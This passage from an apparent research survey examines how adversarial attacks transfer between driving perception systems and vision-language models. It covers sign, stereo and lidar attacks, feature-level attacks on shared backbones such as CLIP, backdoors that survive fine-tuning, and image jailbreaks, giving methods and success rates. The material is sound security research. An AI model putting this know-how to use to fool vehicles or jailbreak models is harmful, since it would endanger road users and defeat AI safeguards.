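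The same design helps a fake sign. If the network recognizes the sign in a share $q$ of frames, the chance of at least one detection in $n$ frames is $1-(1-q)^n$, which is 84% for $q$ = 5% and $n$ = 36. Real frames aren't independent, and a car may need several detections before it accepts a sign, so the true effect is probably smaller, both for attacks that hide signs and for attacks that create them. But the asymmetry still makes attacks that create signs more worrying than their success rates per frame suggest. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks of this type, in which a sign-recognition system reads a pattern as a genuine sign while people see nothing suspicious.

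Memory can't be the only explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack. Differences in cameras, training data and network design probably account for part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67%, but the test can't separate their effects because the commercial software is closed.

The comparison with VLMs depends heavily on which of these causes dominates. Memory is part of the software around the network, so a developer could keep it after replacing the network with a VLM. If memory stopped most of the attacks, the commercial result is mainly evidence about vehicle design. If the attacks failed because the commercial networks were too different from the academic ones, part of the protection came from manufacturers training separately, and they would lose some of it by adopting a common backbone.

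### Lidar and 3D detectors

Signs are the most studied target, but attackers have also transferred adversarial patterns and objects between 3D object detectors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys several such attacks.

One universal perturbation for lidar can be added to scenes of any size. It targets the features inside the detector's backbone instead of the final output, because this improved transfer to other 3D detectors. Attacks on backbone features are thus not specific to VLMs. Another attack, AdvRoad, uses posters that look like part of the road surface to make camera-based detectors report obstacles that do not exist. It worked across detectors and scenes, and its designers confirmed it in physical tests. A third, SABER, places objects in the surroundings and degrades several detectors that build a bird's-eye view of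 the scene from the vehicle's cameras. According to the survey, SABER's results show that these detectors rely too heavily on the context around an object.

These results extend the baseline beyond signs, but it is easy to read too much into them. Reporting that an attack misled several detectors doesn't show how much weaker it was on the second than on the first. Some of the work also doesn't test transfer in the strict sense. In one study, an object misled seven 3D models, but the attacker could see the target model's final outputs, which a roadside attacker may not be able to do. Gupta and Passerone themselves complain that studies differ in their datasets, models, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare directly.

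### Stripes and stereo cameras

Attacks on stereo cameras can spread for a reason that has little to do with training. A stereo system has two cameras side by side and works out distance from how far an object shifts between the two images. The shift, called disparity, is smaller for distant objects. To find it, the software takes a point in the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the best match. *DepthVanish* (2025) gives the search as

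$$d^*(x) = \arg\min_{d} C(x,d)$$

where $C(x,d)$ is the mismatch between pixel $x$ in the left image and pixel $x-d$ in the right. If a surface has a pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels, the match looks almost as good after a shift of one whole repeat, or two, or any number $n$:

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$$

If a truck 15 meters ahead has a true disparity of 20 pixels and a pattern on its back that repeats every 5 pixels, disparities of 15 and 25 pixels fit about as well as the true one. A disparity of 25 pixels would put the truck at 12 meters, and 15 pixels would put it at 20 meters.

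This ambiguity is geometric, so it can affect a conventional algorithm with no learned weights as well as a neural network. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, found the same weakness in multiple sensors, algorithms and AI models. In one test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Stripes on a fence can cause the same kind of mistake without an attacker.

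The university's announcement does not list the algorithms and models, give success rates, or say whether one pattern fooled several of them. Systems that share a weakness may still need different patterns, because the size of the distance error depends on the width of the stripes relative to the gap between the two cameras. The same stripes should therefore produce different errors in two cars with differently spaced cameras.

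Learned stereo models also resist the simplest version of the attack. In *DepthVanish*, a learned model estimated a distance of 7.1 meters to a patch with a plain repeated pattern that was 7 meters from the cameras. The model presumably used the rest of the scene to reject the false matches. Leaving regular gaps in the repeated texture, which formed stripes, made the attack much stronger. It then worked on two learned models, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and on a commercial depth camera, Intel's RealSense.

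*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested transfer more directly. Existing attacks, which adjust individual pixels to suit one model, transferred poorly across nine stereo models. The researchers then searched among simple visual patterns for ones that violate the assumptions of stereo matching in general, and these transferred better. They also mounted industrial cameras on a small ground vehicle, at about the height and spacing found on real cars, and drove it up to their patches. Even in low light, the models misjudged the disparity of more than 40% of the pixels measured.

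An attack spreads further when it targets something the systems share than when it exploits the details of one set of weights. Stereo vision systems all work by matching two images, and a developer can't remove that reliance by training a separate network, although Rampazzi's team has changed both the conventional algorithms and the AI models to handle repeated patterns better. A VLM that never matches a left image to a right one would not have this weakness.

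These errors can also affect the rest of the vehicle's software. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that covers an object and blends it into the background from many viewpoints. In a full perception stack, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

### Can an attacker know in advance?

A transfer rate is an average over many attempts, but an attacker may care about only one. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an objection from Katzir and Elovici (2021) that predicting whether a specific adversarial example will fool an unseen model is nearly impossible in a black-box setting. Researchers who report only averages therefore overstate the practical danger, since a failed attempt may have serious consequences for a real attacker. For example, someone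 who alters a road sign without fooling the system has still left evidence in public.

The commercial tests support this. An attacker could not have used the original papers' success rates to tell the two combinations that worked from the 28 that didn't.

But the objection holds only if the attacker can't test the attack beforehand, and anyone who buys or rents the right car can. They can try printed signs on a private road and keep whatever works. Because the cars in a fleet generally run the same software, a sign that works on one is good evidence that it will work on the others. Testing on a robotaxi is harder, because its operator doesn't sell it and may notice strange behavior.

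The objection is also weaker if the attacker wants to disrupt any car, anywhere, since such a person can accept a low success rate when each attempt takes little money or effort. Unpredictability also gives defenders only limited reassurance, because a manufacturer can't tell from an attack's record on other models whether its own cars are safe.

### The baseline in numbers

Four of these results report success on both the original and the new target, so they allow a rough transfer rate.

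| Attack | Original target | New target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal digital perturbation (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | VGG-19: 78% of images | Five other classifiers: over 53% each | About 0.7 or higher |
| Stop-sign poster in the lab (Eykholt and colleagues) | YOLOv2: over 85% of frames | Faster R-CNN: 85.9% | About 1 |
| The same type of poster outdoors | YOLOv2: 72.5% of frames | Faster R-CNN: 40.2% | 0.55 |
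| Published sign attacks on commercial cars (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*) | Academic models: 51.6% on average | Commercial systems: 2 of 30 combinations | 0.13 |

The 0.13 in the last row is only a guide because it mixes an average of published success rates with a count of combinations. That row also reflects every difference between an academic model and a finished car, including the camera and the sign memory. In the other rows, little changes besides the network.

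Results from a test of driving VLMs have to be compared with the row that matches the test's conditions. If a patch transferred between two VLMs in a simulator at a rate of 0.6, that would be no higher than the rate Eykholt and colleagues measured between two ordinary detectors in the lab, and close to the rate they measured outdoors. Comparing it with the 0.13 from commercial cars would make VLMs look far more vulnerable than the evidence warrants.

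The table has no row for reuse across tasks because all four results come from networks doing the same job. None of these studies measured what a pattern that hides stop signs does to a separate lane or pedestrian network. Pulfer and colleagues found that an attack designed for segmentation did much less damage to classification, which suggests that attacks would have a low success rate across tasks, but their two tasks shared an encoder, unlike the separate networks in an older vehicle. The baseline therefore has the least evidence on reuse across tasks, where a shared backbone could make the most difference.

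## Does a model built on a public backbone inherit its weaknesses?

A model usually inherits its public backbone's weaknesses if the developer freezes the backbone or adapts it with LoRA. An attack designed on the public encoder then works on the finished model nearly as well as one designed on that model directly. Full fine-tuning is less predictable. It removed almost all of the attack's damage in one set of experiments and very little in another. The same research shows that attacks can transfer from one task to another, which researchers rarely tested on task-specific networks. Almost all of this evidence comes from small digital changes to ordinary photographs, not from patches in road scenes.

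### Attacking features instead of answers

An output-level attack uses the gradients of both the encoder, $f$, and the head, the part of the model that turns features into an answer. A feature-level attack ignores the head and solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\epsilon$ is the budget and cos is the cosine similarity. The attacker can solve this with PGD and needs no label for the image.

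A simplified case shows why a feature-level attack can affect many tasks. Suppose each head computes a score $w \cdot z$ from the features $z$ with its own weights $w$. An output-level attack on the first head moves $z$ in the direction that changes $w_1 \cdot z$ the most. If $w_2$ is perpendicular to $w_1$, the second head's score doesn't change. A feature-level attack is meant to reverse $z$. Full success would give $-cz$ for some positive number $c$, and every head's score would change sign, whatever its task. Real attacks don't fully reverse the features, but Pulfer and colleagues lowered the similarity between the original and attacked versions of one DINOv2 feature, a summary of the whole image, from 1 to −0.8.

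They compared the two kinds of attack on a small version of DINOv2, with a frozen encoder and separate heads for classification and segmentation. The segmentation scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures, from 0 to 100, how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Output-level, on classification | 0.0% | 19.8 |
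| Output-level, on segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2 |
| Feature-level | 0.1% | 11.6 |

The feature-level attack came within three points of the best specialized attack on both tasks. But the classification attack also did most of the possible damage to segmentation, so output-level attacks can transfer between tasks when the heads share an encoder. The feature-level attack is still more reliable across tasks, because the segmentation attack left classification at 40.6%.

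*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports an attack on the internal structure of CLIP and similar encoders that disrupted captioning, image retrieval and depth estimation, as well as classification and segmentation. Depth estimation is the closest of these to what a vehicle's cameras are used for.

In a VLM, the disturbance also has to get through the projector to the language model. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, proved that it does in a simple case. If the projector is a single matrix $W_a$ and the attack changes the encoder's features by $\Delta z_v$, the change $\Delta z_m$ that reaches the language model satisfies

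$$\|\Delta z_m\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W_a)\,\|\Delta z_v\|$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W_a)$ is the smallest factor by which the matrix can stretch or shrink a list of features. If this factor is 0.5, at least half of the disturbance gets through. The result requires the factor to be above zero, so that no change in the features disappears entirely. A projector with two layers that merges neighboring patches, like the one in Qwen3-VL, comes with no such guarantee. Nor does the inequality show that the language model will give a wrong answer, only that its input will change.

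An attacker also has to choose which features to disturb. CLIP produces a patch token for each square of the image and a class token that summarizes the whole image. VLMs typically use the patch tokens. Mei and colleagues calculated that, for an encoder that divides the image into 256 squares, an attack on the class token disturbs the language model's input less than a fifth as much as an equally strong attack on the patch tokens. Earlier attacks aimed at the class token may therefore have made VLMs look safer than they are.

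With perturbation budgets of only 2/255 and 4/255, Mei and colleagues reduced VLMs' captioning scores by up to 94.5% and their question-answering accuracy by up to 75.7%. White-box attacks designed for one task did little harm to the other. The attacker in this test had the exact encoder used in the target VLMs.

### One encoder, more than 20 models

In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave the first broad demonstration that models can inherit weaknesses from a public vision-language encoder. They designed perturbations on a CLIP encoder, without accessing or querying the finished models they were targeting. They then tested the perturbations on more than 20 models that other researchers had built on CLIP for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering.

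Their method, patch representation misalignment, lowers the cosine similarity separately for every patch in every layer of the encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{p} \frac{f_l^{\,p} \cdot f_l'^{\,p}}{\|f_l^{\,p}\|\,\|f_l'^{\,p}\|}$$

Here $f_l^{\,p}$ is the feature of patch $p$ in layer $l$ for the original image, and $f_l'^{\,p}$ is the same feature for the altered image. It matters to cover every patch because the attacker doesn't know which part of the image the target will use, and every layer because some models, including Qwen3-VL, take features from the middle of the encoder.

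With a perturbation budget of 8/255, patch representation misalignment reduced the segmentation model SAN from 54.1 to 6.1 mIoU. An attack designed for SAN's output, made with full access to the model, reduced it to 7.1. The difference between the two methods was much larger on other models. For example, the attack designed for SAN's output reduced the segmentation model ZegFormer from 41.3 to 27.9 mIoU, while patch representation misalignment reduced it to 9.1.

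Question answering held up better. The accuracy of LLaVA, an open VLM, fell from 54.1% to 37.6%, a relative loss of about 30%. Hu and colleagues suggest that VLMs can answer many questions from patterns in language without relying much on the image. Pulfer and colleagues' results for PaliGemma fit this explanation. Its accuracy fell by about a fifth on yes-or-no questions, from 95.9% to 76.0%, and by almost half on questions about numbers, from 72.5% to 38.7%. A model that guesses will still get many yes-or-no questions right. A driving model asked whether the road is clear could likewise give the usual answer without properly perceiving the road, so the drop in benchmark accuracy may understate how much visual information the attack destroyed.

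Hu and colleagues also used a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, than the ViT-L/14 in LLaVA. Mei and colleagues used ViT-L/14 itself and did much more damage with a smaller budget, although they tested on different sets of questions. The effect is clearer in segmentation, where a version of SAN with the larger encoder kept 14.4 of its 57.7 mIoU, compared with 6.1 for the version whose encoder matched the attackers' in size. An attacker can therefore use a related encoder as a surrogate, but will do better with an exact copy.

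The object detectors in the test use what CLIP learned from the web to look for types of object that were not in their detection training data. The best attack cut their average score to 29% of normal on familiar types and to 14% on unfamiliar ones. If driving models behave the same way, attacks would do the most harm in the rare scenes that a VLM is meant to interpret.

Some perturbations caused the same mistake in several models. In one image, most of the models reported a person who wasn't there. Hu and colleagues think the detectors often falsely report people because people are the most common object in their training data. In a vehicle, such a false report might trigger needless braking, which is dangerous but different from missing a real pedestrian.

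The attackers tried only to make the features wrong, so they did not choose this mistake. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder goal, where an attack succeeds only if the finished model gives one particular wrong answer. Success rates for untargeted attacks are a poor guide to how often an attacker could make a vehicle mistake a red light for a green one.

### How much does the common origin add?

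Attacks transfer even between networks that don't share a backbone, so the damage to 20 CLIP-based models doesn't by itself show that CLIP made them more vulnerable.

An experiment in the appendix to Hu and colleagues' paper comes closest to measuring the difference CLIP made. It repeats the attack with two surrogate encoders of the same architecture, one trained to match images with captions, as CLIP is, and the other trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The targets are CLIP-based segmentation models, some with a different type of encoder, ConvNeXt.

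| Target and its encoder | No attack (mIoU) | Attack from CLIP-type surrogate | Attack from ImageNet surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg, ViT-B | 46.2 | 4.2 | 24.4 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-L | 50.4 | 22.4 | 36.9 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-B | 46.2 | 11.6 | 25.5 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | 63.2 | 34.4 | 52.4 |

Across all seven targets, the ImageNet surrogate did between 37% and 60% as much damage as the CLIP-type surrogate. Using a surrogate with the same kind of training as the target thus roughly doubled the damage, but an attacker without one could still do substantial harm. Matching the target's architecture did not always help. In the main experiment, a ConvNeXt surrogate did slightly more damage to ZegFormer than a ViT-B surrogate did, even though ZegFormer's encoder is a ViT-B.

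The comparison changes only the surrogate, while every target is built on CLIP. It therefore shows how much an attacker gains from having a CLIP-type encoder, but doesn't test whether choosing one makes a developer's model more vulnerable. The two surrogates also learned from different images, and an ImageNet classifier may be a poorer surrogate for any target. To isolate the effect of the developer's choice, researchers would have to attack comparable models with and without CLIP, giving the attacker equally good information about each.

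Pulfer and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between families of encoders, using 18 public models from seven families that differ mainly in their training method. Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. Two families, DINO and MSN, were the most affected, and the researchers could not explain why. An attack was more likely to work on a different-sized model from the same family, but not consistently.

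Their standard perturbation was very faint, at 40 dB, so they repeated part of the test at 32 dB, which makes the typical change about 2.5 times as large. The surrogate was an encoder called iBOT, and the target was DINOv2, which classified about 90% of clean images correctly. A feature-level attack with ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy only to 85.5%, but optimizing the perturbation over transformed copies of the image reduced it to 39.2%. Hu and colleagues, who found much more transfer, also optimized over randomly resized copies. Part of the apparent protection between model families therefore came from testing with a faint perturbation and a simple attack.

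Research on detectors of fake images supports a middle position. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), perturbations designed on DINOv2 fooled a CLIP-based detector on 31% of images and a detector based on Swin, another encoder, on 28%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depends strongly on how the surrogate and target models are related, and that shared pretraining has a large effect. It also suggests that models with different architectures can develop common weaknesses if they learn from the same data. Two carmakers using different backbones could therefore share weaknesses if both backbones were trained on the same web images.

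A low transfer rate may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong surrogate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* notes that an attacker who can probe the target can try several surrogates and use the one that works, so keeping the model secret is not enough to protect it. VLMs with independently trained components can still resist attacks that combine many surrogates.

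### Freezing, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Pulfer and colleagues also tested whether adapting an encoder protects it. They adapted each of three public encoders to classify ImageNet photographs, then attacked the adapted versions with perturbations designed on the originals. The table shows the adapted versions' accuracy under the feature-level attack.

| Public encoder | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
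|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA's design explains why it barely helped. At rank 8, the added matrix $A$ picks out at most eight of the 1,024 dimensions of a typical input, and the layer processes the rest exactly as it does in the public model. LoRA can still change the output substantially if the image has strong features in those eight dimensions.

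Full fine-tuning can change every dimension. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) analyzes how this affects attacks. The attacker follows the gradients of the public weights $\phi$, while the target has weights $\phi + \Delta\phi$. As fine-tuning changes the weights, the two sets of gradients agree less. This weakens the attack, as reduced gradient agreement also does between separately trained networks.

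The 92.4% for DINOv2 is about what the frozen version scored on clean images, so full fine-tuning made this attack almost harmless. Output-level attacks weren't much more effective, and the three fully fine-tuned models still scored 92.0%, 77.1% and 75.7% under them.

Arakelyan and colleagues studied adaptation on a much larger scale. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones using four datasets, updating either the whole network or only new layers on top of the backbone. They then attacked the classifiers with perturbations designed on other classifiers from the same backbone, in about 20,000 pairings. They also tried a "backbone attack", a feature-level attack that uses only the public backbone.

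The backbone attack was almost as strong as a white-box attack and beat nearly all the attacks from related classifiers. In another test, the attacker knew everything about how the developer had adapted a backbone but did not have the weights. This knowledge helped the attacker no more than having the backbone's weights alone. If this result extends to driving models, a carmaker that uses a public backbone would gain little by keeping its driving data and training methods secret.

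The backbone attack also beat a black-box attack that queries the target, but this result warrants caution because the researchers allowed the black-box attack only 10 queries per image. They cite between 1,000 and 100,000 queries as the usual requirement, and with that many the black-box attack might have won.

The success rate also counts images that the target would have misclassified without an attack, which makes weak models look more vulnerable than they are. The highest average, 99%, was for models built on AlexNet, a 2012 network, which had been pretrained to color black-and-white photographs. Those models may well have misclassified many clean images too. The other backbones were ResNets and small vision transformers. None of the backbones came from a VLM.

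Arakelyan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, greatly weakened attacks designed on related classifiers. This is in line with Pulfer and colleagues' results. But Arakelyan and colleagues describe the backbone attack as highly effective regardless of how the developer had trained the target.

### Does full fine-tuning protect a model?

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked fine-tuned models in *Downstream Transfer Attack*. Their method also reduces the cosine similarity of features, but for each image it concentrates on the layers of the public encoder where the similarity falls the most. They tested it on three public encoders, each adapted to ten classification datasets. The average success rate was 93.1% after full fine-tuning and 95.2% after LoRA.

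This seems to contradict Pulfer and colleagues, whose attack left fully fine-tuned models with 84–92% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also count images that a model misclassifies without any attack as successes, which could account for some of the difference but explains little of the overall result. One of their models classified only 48% of clean aircraft photographs correctly, so the measured success rate would have been 52% with no attack. But according to the clean accuracies they list, the fully fine-tuned models misclassified only about 14% of clean images on average, compared with 93% under attack. On CIFAR-10, where the models were over 98% accurate on clean images, the attack still succeeded on 75–92% of images.

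The size of the perturbation probably matters more. Zheng and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 10/255. If every pixel changed by that much, the result would measure 28 dB, and the typical change would be almost four times as large as at Pulfer and colleagues' 40 dB.

An attack's success also depends on which of the encoder's layers it targets. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the last layer, which worked best on the frozen encoder. Full fine-tuning may change that layer more than earlier ones, because it has to produce features for the new task. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the best layers to attack depended on how the encoder was pretrained, such as the early layers for MAE and the middle layers for DINO. An older method, PAP, disturbs early layers with a single pattern for all images. It succeeded on 95% of images with fully fine-tuned MAE models but only 23% with DINO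 models. A developer who tested a DINO model with PAP alone might therefore conclude that fine-tuning had made it fairly safe, even though attacks on the middle layers work better.

The amount of retraining may be a third factor. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet. Most of Zheng and colleagues' datasets were much smaller, so their encoders may have changed less. The new task also seems to matter. With the DINO encoder, the attack succeeded only 37% of the time after full fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, compared with 78% after LoRA on the same data. On photographs of pets, it succeeded about 95% of the time with either method.

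The two studies therefore measured different things and could both be right. Full fine-tuning protected models from a faint attack on the last layer, but usually not from a stronger attack on better-chosen layers. It sometimes weakened these attacks considerably and never made them much more effective on average, but a developer can't assume that it is a defense.

Zheng and colleagues also tested tasks closer to driving. Their attack reduced a fully adapted object detector's average precision from 51.5 to 35.6 and a segmentation model's mIoU from 48.1 to 15.5. PAP's single pattern did almost as well, reducing the scores to 35.7 and 17.5. Both models were built on the MAE encoder, PAP's best case, but the result shows that one pattern can work across images and after a change of task. The detector kept more than two thirds of its precision, so the 93% success rate for classification is a poor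 estimate of how often a vehicle would miss an obstacle.

### What this means for driving models

Mei and colleagues' attacks did the most damage when the target model used a frozen public encoder, and a carmaker that freezes one creates the same conditions. Alpamayo's weights are also public, and whether a carmaker's version inherits its weaknesses depends on how the carmaker adapts it.

For many carmakers, that step will be distillation. Pulfer and colleagues' data cover one example, the smaller DINOv2 models, which Meta distilled from the largest one. Attacks were more likely to transfer between models of different sizes in the same family than between families, but they didn't transfer reliably. A student distilled from Alpamayo might therefore inherit only some of its weaknesses.

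An encoder's size may also affect how easy it is to attack. Zheng and colleagues' attack succeeded 93% of the time on the smallest of three related encoders and 75% on the largest, averaged over four datasets. Pulfer and colleagues also found smaller encoders easier to attack. Small models are better suited to vehicle computers, so a distilled student could be easier to fool with an attack designed on its own weights, even if it resists attacks designed on its teacher.

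An attacker targeting XPENG's or Waymo's private encoders would probably have to use an encoder from another family. The success rates for frozen, LoRA-adapted and fine-tuned copies would then not apply. Tests of feature-level attacks on driving VLMs provide more direct evidence than tests on photograph classifiers.

### Backdoors

A model can also inherit a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger, planted on purpose, for example by poisoning the training data. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added faint reflections to 10% of the training images in DriveLM, a set of driving scenes with questions and answers, and put long, irrelevant text in front of the correct answers. Two VLMs trained on this data learned to add such text when an image contained a reflection, but the success rate ranged from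 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the added text. The attack delayed the answers more than it made them wrong. In one case, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words, which would matter in a vehicle that waits for the text before acting.

An attacker who publishes a tampered backbone doesn't need access to the developer's driving data if the backdoor survives the developer's own training. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), a backdoor in a CLIP encoder still worked 94% of the time after fine-tuning on 30,000 clean images. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) placed a backdoor in the parts of robot-control models that fine-tuning changes least. After fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoor worked in 95% of trials on one simulated benchmark and 80% on real robots, compared with 32% and 37% for an earlier method. *Poison-then-Hide*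 (2026) describes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so a developer who tests the downloaded encoder before adapting it could miss it. This backdoor worked 55% of the time after LoRA adaptation of a small image classifier.

A backdoor requires someone to tamper with the weights or the data before the developer uses them, whereas anyone with a copy of a clean public encoder can search it for adversarial perturbations. A carmaker that gets its backbone directly from a publisher it trusts avoids the easiest route for tampered weights, but its encoder will still have the weaknesses that an attacker can find in the public copy.

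## Why do some image attacks fail to carry over between vision-language models?

Whether an image attack carries over to another VLM depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Images designed to make a model write harmful text have mostly failed on other models, even those with the same vision encoder, while images designed to make it describe a different scene have worked on commercial models whose weights are private. This matters for vehicles because an attacker on the road has more use for a false scene than for harmful text.

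### More than 40 models and almost no transfer

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with a harmful request it would normally refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimized single images to jailbreak models across many different requests, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. They attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built themselves.

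Each image worked on the model that the researchers had used to design it, and finding one took fewer than 500 rounds of optimization. The images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder, language model or kind of safety training. Images optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

The attacks' failure to transfer between models with the same vision encoder is surprising, because attacks on CLIP badly damaged the models built on it. Most of the VLMs came from the public Prismatic collection, whose developers trained the projector and the language model but not the vision encoder. Two models with the same encoder therefore computed the same features from the attacker's image.

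Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for models similar enough for an attack to transfer. They took four VLMs with the same encoder, language model and random starting weights in the projector. Three were trained on additional data. An image designed to attack the fourth raised the others' harmfulness score, as rated by the language model Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model's score was about 87.5%.

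The other exception was between checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. An image designed on a model after one pass through its training data became less effective the longer training continued. After three passes, the model's score under attack was about 40%, not much above the 30% it scored without an attack.

In a related test, the target's developers had trained the projector alone before training it with the language model. This small difference stopped the attack completely. Even an image optimized on eight close relatives of the target failed, although the same approach scored close to the maximum on the other near-copies. Successive software versions for one vehicle might be near-copies like these, but an attacker would need the weights of several of them.

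Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that jailbreak images may fail to transfer because the attacker has too much freedom. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about 10<sup>2,000,000</sup> forms, compared with about 10<sup>100</sup> for a typical text attack of 20 tokens. With that many options, an optimizer can find an image that works on one model, or eight, without finding anything that works on models in general. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible, and Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since reported one in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Partly with the help of an added text prompt, it raised the rate of harmful replies across five unseen open models from 6% to 52% on one benchmark.

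### The same function from different features

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal features usually can't unless the two models' features are aligned. They prove this for a simple case.

Suppose network A turns an input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. Network B has different features and different weights:

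$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w$$

where $Q$ is an invertible matrix that relates the two sets of features. The matrices cancel, so B gives the same output as A for every input:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x)$$

Both networks agree on every input, including altered ones. If an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, both output $f(x+\delta)$, so the attack transfers perfectly.

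The result is different if the attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the features. A's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, but B's output becomes

$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)+\delta) = f(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

The attack does the same harm to both networks only if $w\cdot(Q\delta) = w\cdot\delta$. Suppose A has two features and its output is the first one. B has the same two features in the opposite order, so its output is its second feature. Adding 1 to the first feature of each network raises A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged.

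Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens if $Q$ is a random rotation. The most damaging $\delta$ of a given length for A points in the same direction as $w$. The share of the harm that reaches B is then

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so $R$ is close to zero. For $H$ features, its average size and the chance of a large value are

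$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr(|R|\ge t) \le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

With 1,024 features, the effect on B averages about 2.5% of the effect on A, and the chance that it reaches 10% is at most 1.2%. Both figures measure only the size of the effect. Half of all rotations push B's output in the direction opposite to the one the attacker wanted.

### Is an image an input or a set of features?

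An image attack changes pixels, which are an input, so the proof alone would suggest that it transfers. Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite. Gupta and colleagues reconcile the two with an analogy. They treat text as the true input to a VLM built by attaching an encoder to a finished language model. The image reaches the language model as features from the projector, so changing the image is more like changing the model's internal state directly.

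The analogy is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover it, because the proof assumes that both networks give the same output for every input. Two VLMs may agree about ordinary photographs and still respond differently to an image optimized against one of them. The evidence for the explanation is therefore mainly experimental.

In the first, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights. Pixel changes worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Changes to internal features were much less successful on new networks. They transferred best from the first layer, perhaps because the networks' features had diverged least there.

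Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Other researchers had already shown that text attacks can transfer between these models. Gupta's team instead optimized 80 artificial word vectors, which enter the model directly and need not match real words. These vectors mostly failed on other language models, even though the models had the same number of features.

They then attacked 16 of the Prismatic VLMs with text alone. They designed each text using two models and tested it on the other 14. Success on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%, so attacks could transfer between these VLMs, at least as text.

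The theory also predicts that feature attacks should transfer between models with nearly the same features, because $Q$ is then close to the identity matrix, which leaves every list of numbers unchanged. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama language model on three datasets, saving copies along the way to produce 13 related models. The average cosine similarity between the features of any two was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed language models. Artificial word vectors designed on one of the 13 models consistently transferred to the others, often at full strength.

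Immediately after the projector, no two VLMs still had similar features for the same photographs. By the final layer, VLMs with the same underlying language model had similar features again. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and optimized the projector's output directly, the attacks transferred to other VLMs. They conclude that differences between projectors stop image jailbreaks from transferring. This fits the earlier result that training the projector in a separate stage was enough to stop an attack from transferring between near-copies.

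The explanation has limits, most of which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Real networks differ by more than a rotation. The artificial word vectors gave erratic results even on the models they had attacked. The cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.05 come from language models, and nobody has shown what level of similarity an image attack needs. All the VLMs were built by adding an encoder to a finished language model, whereas most large commercial models learn from images and text together.

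### Attacks that reach commercial models

Attackers with a different goal have been much more successful. They choose a source image $x_s$ and a target image $x_t$, then look for a faint perturbation that gives the source image the features of the target. Using several surrogate encoders makes the result less dependent on any one of them:

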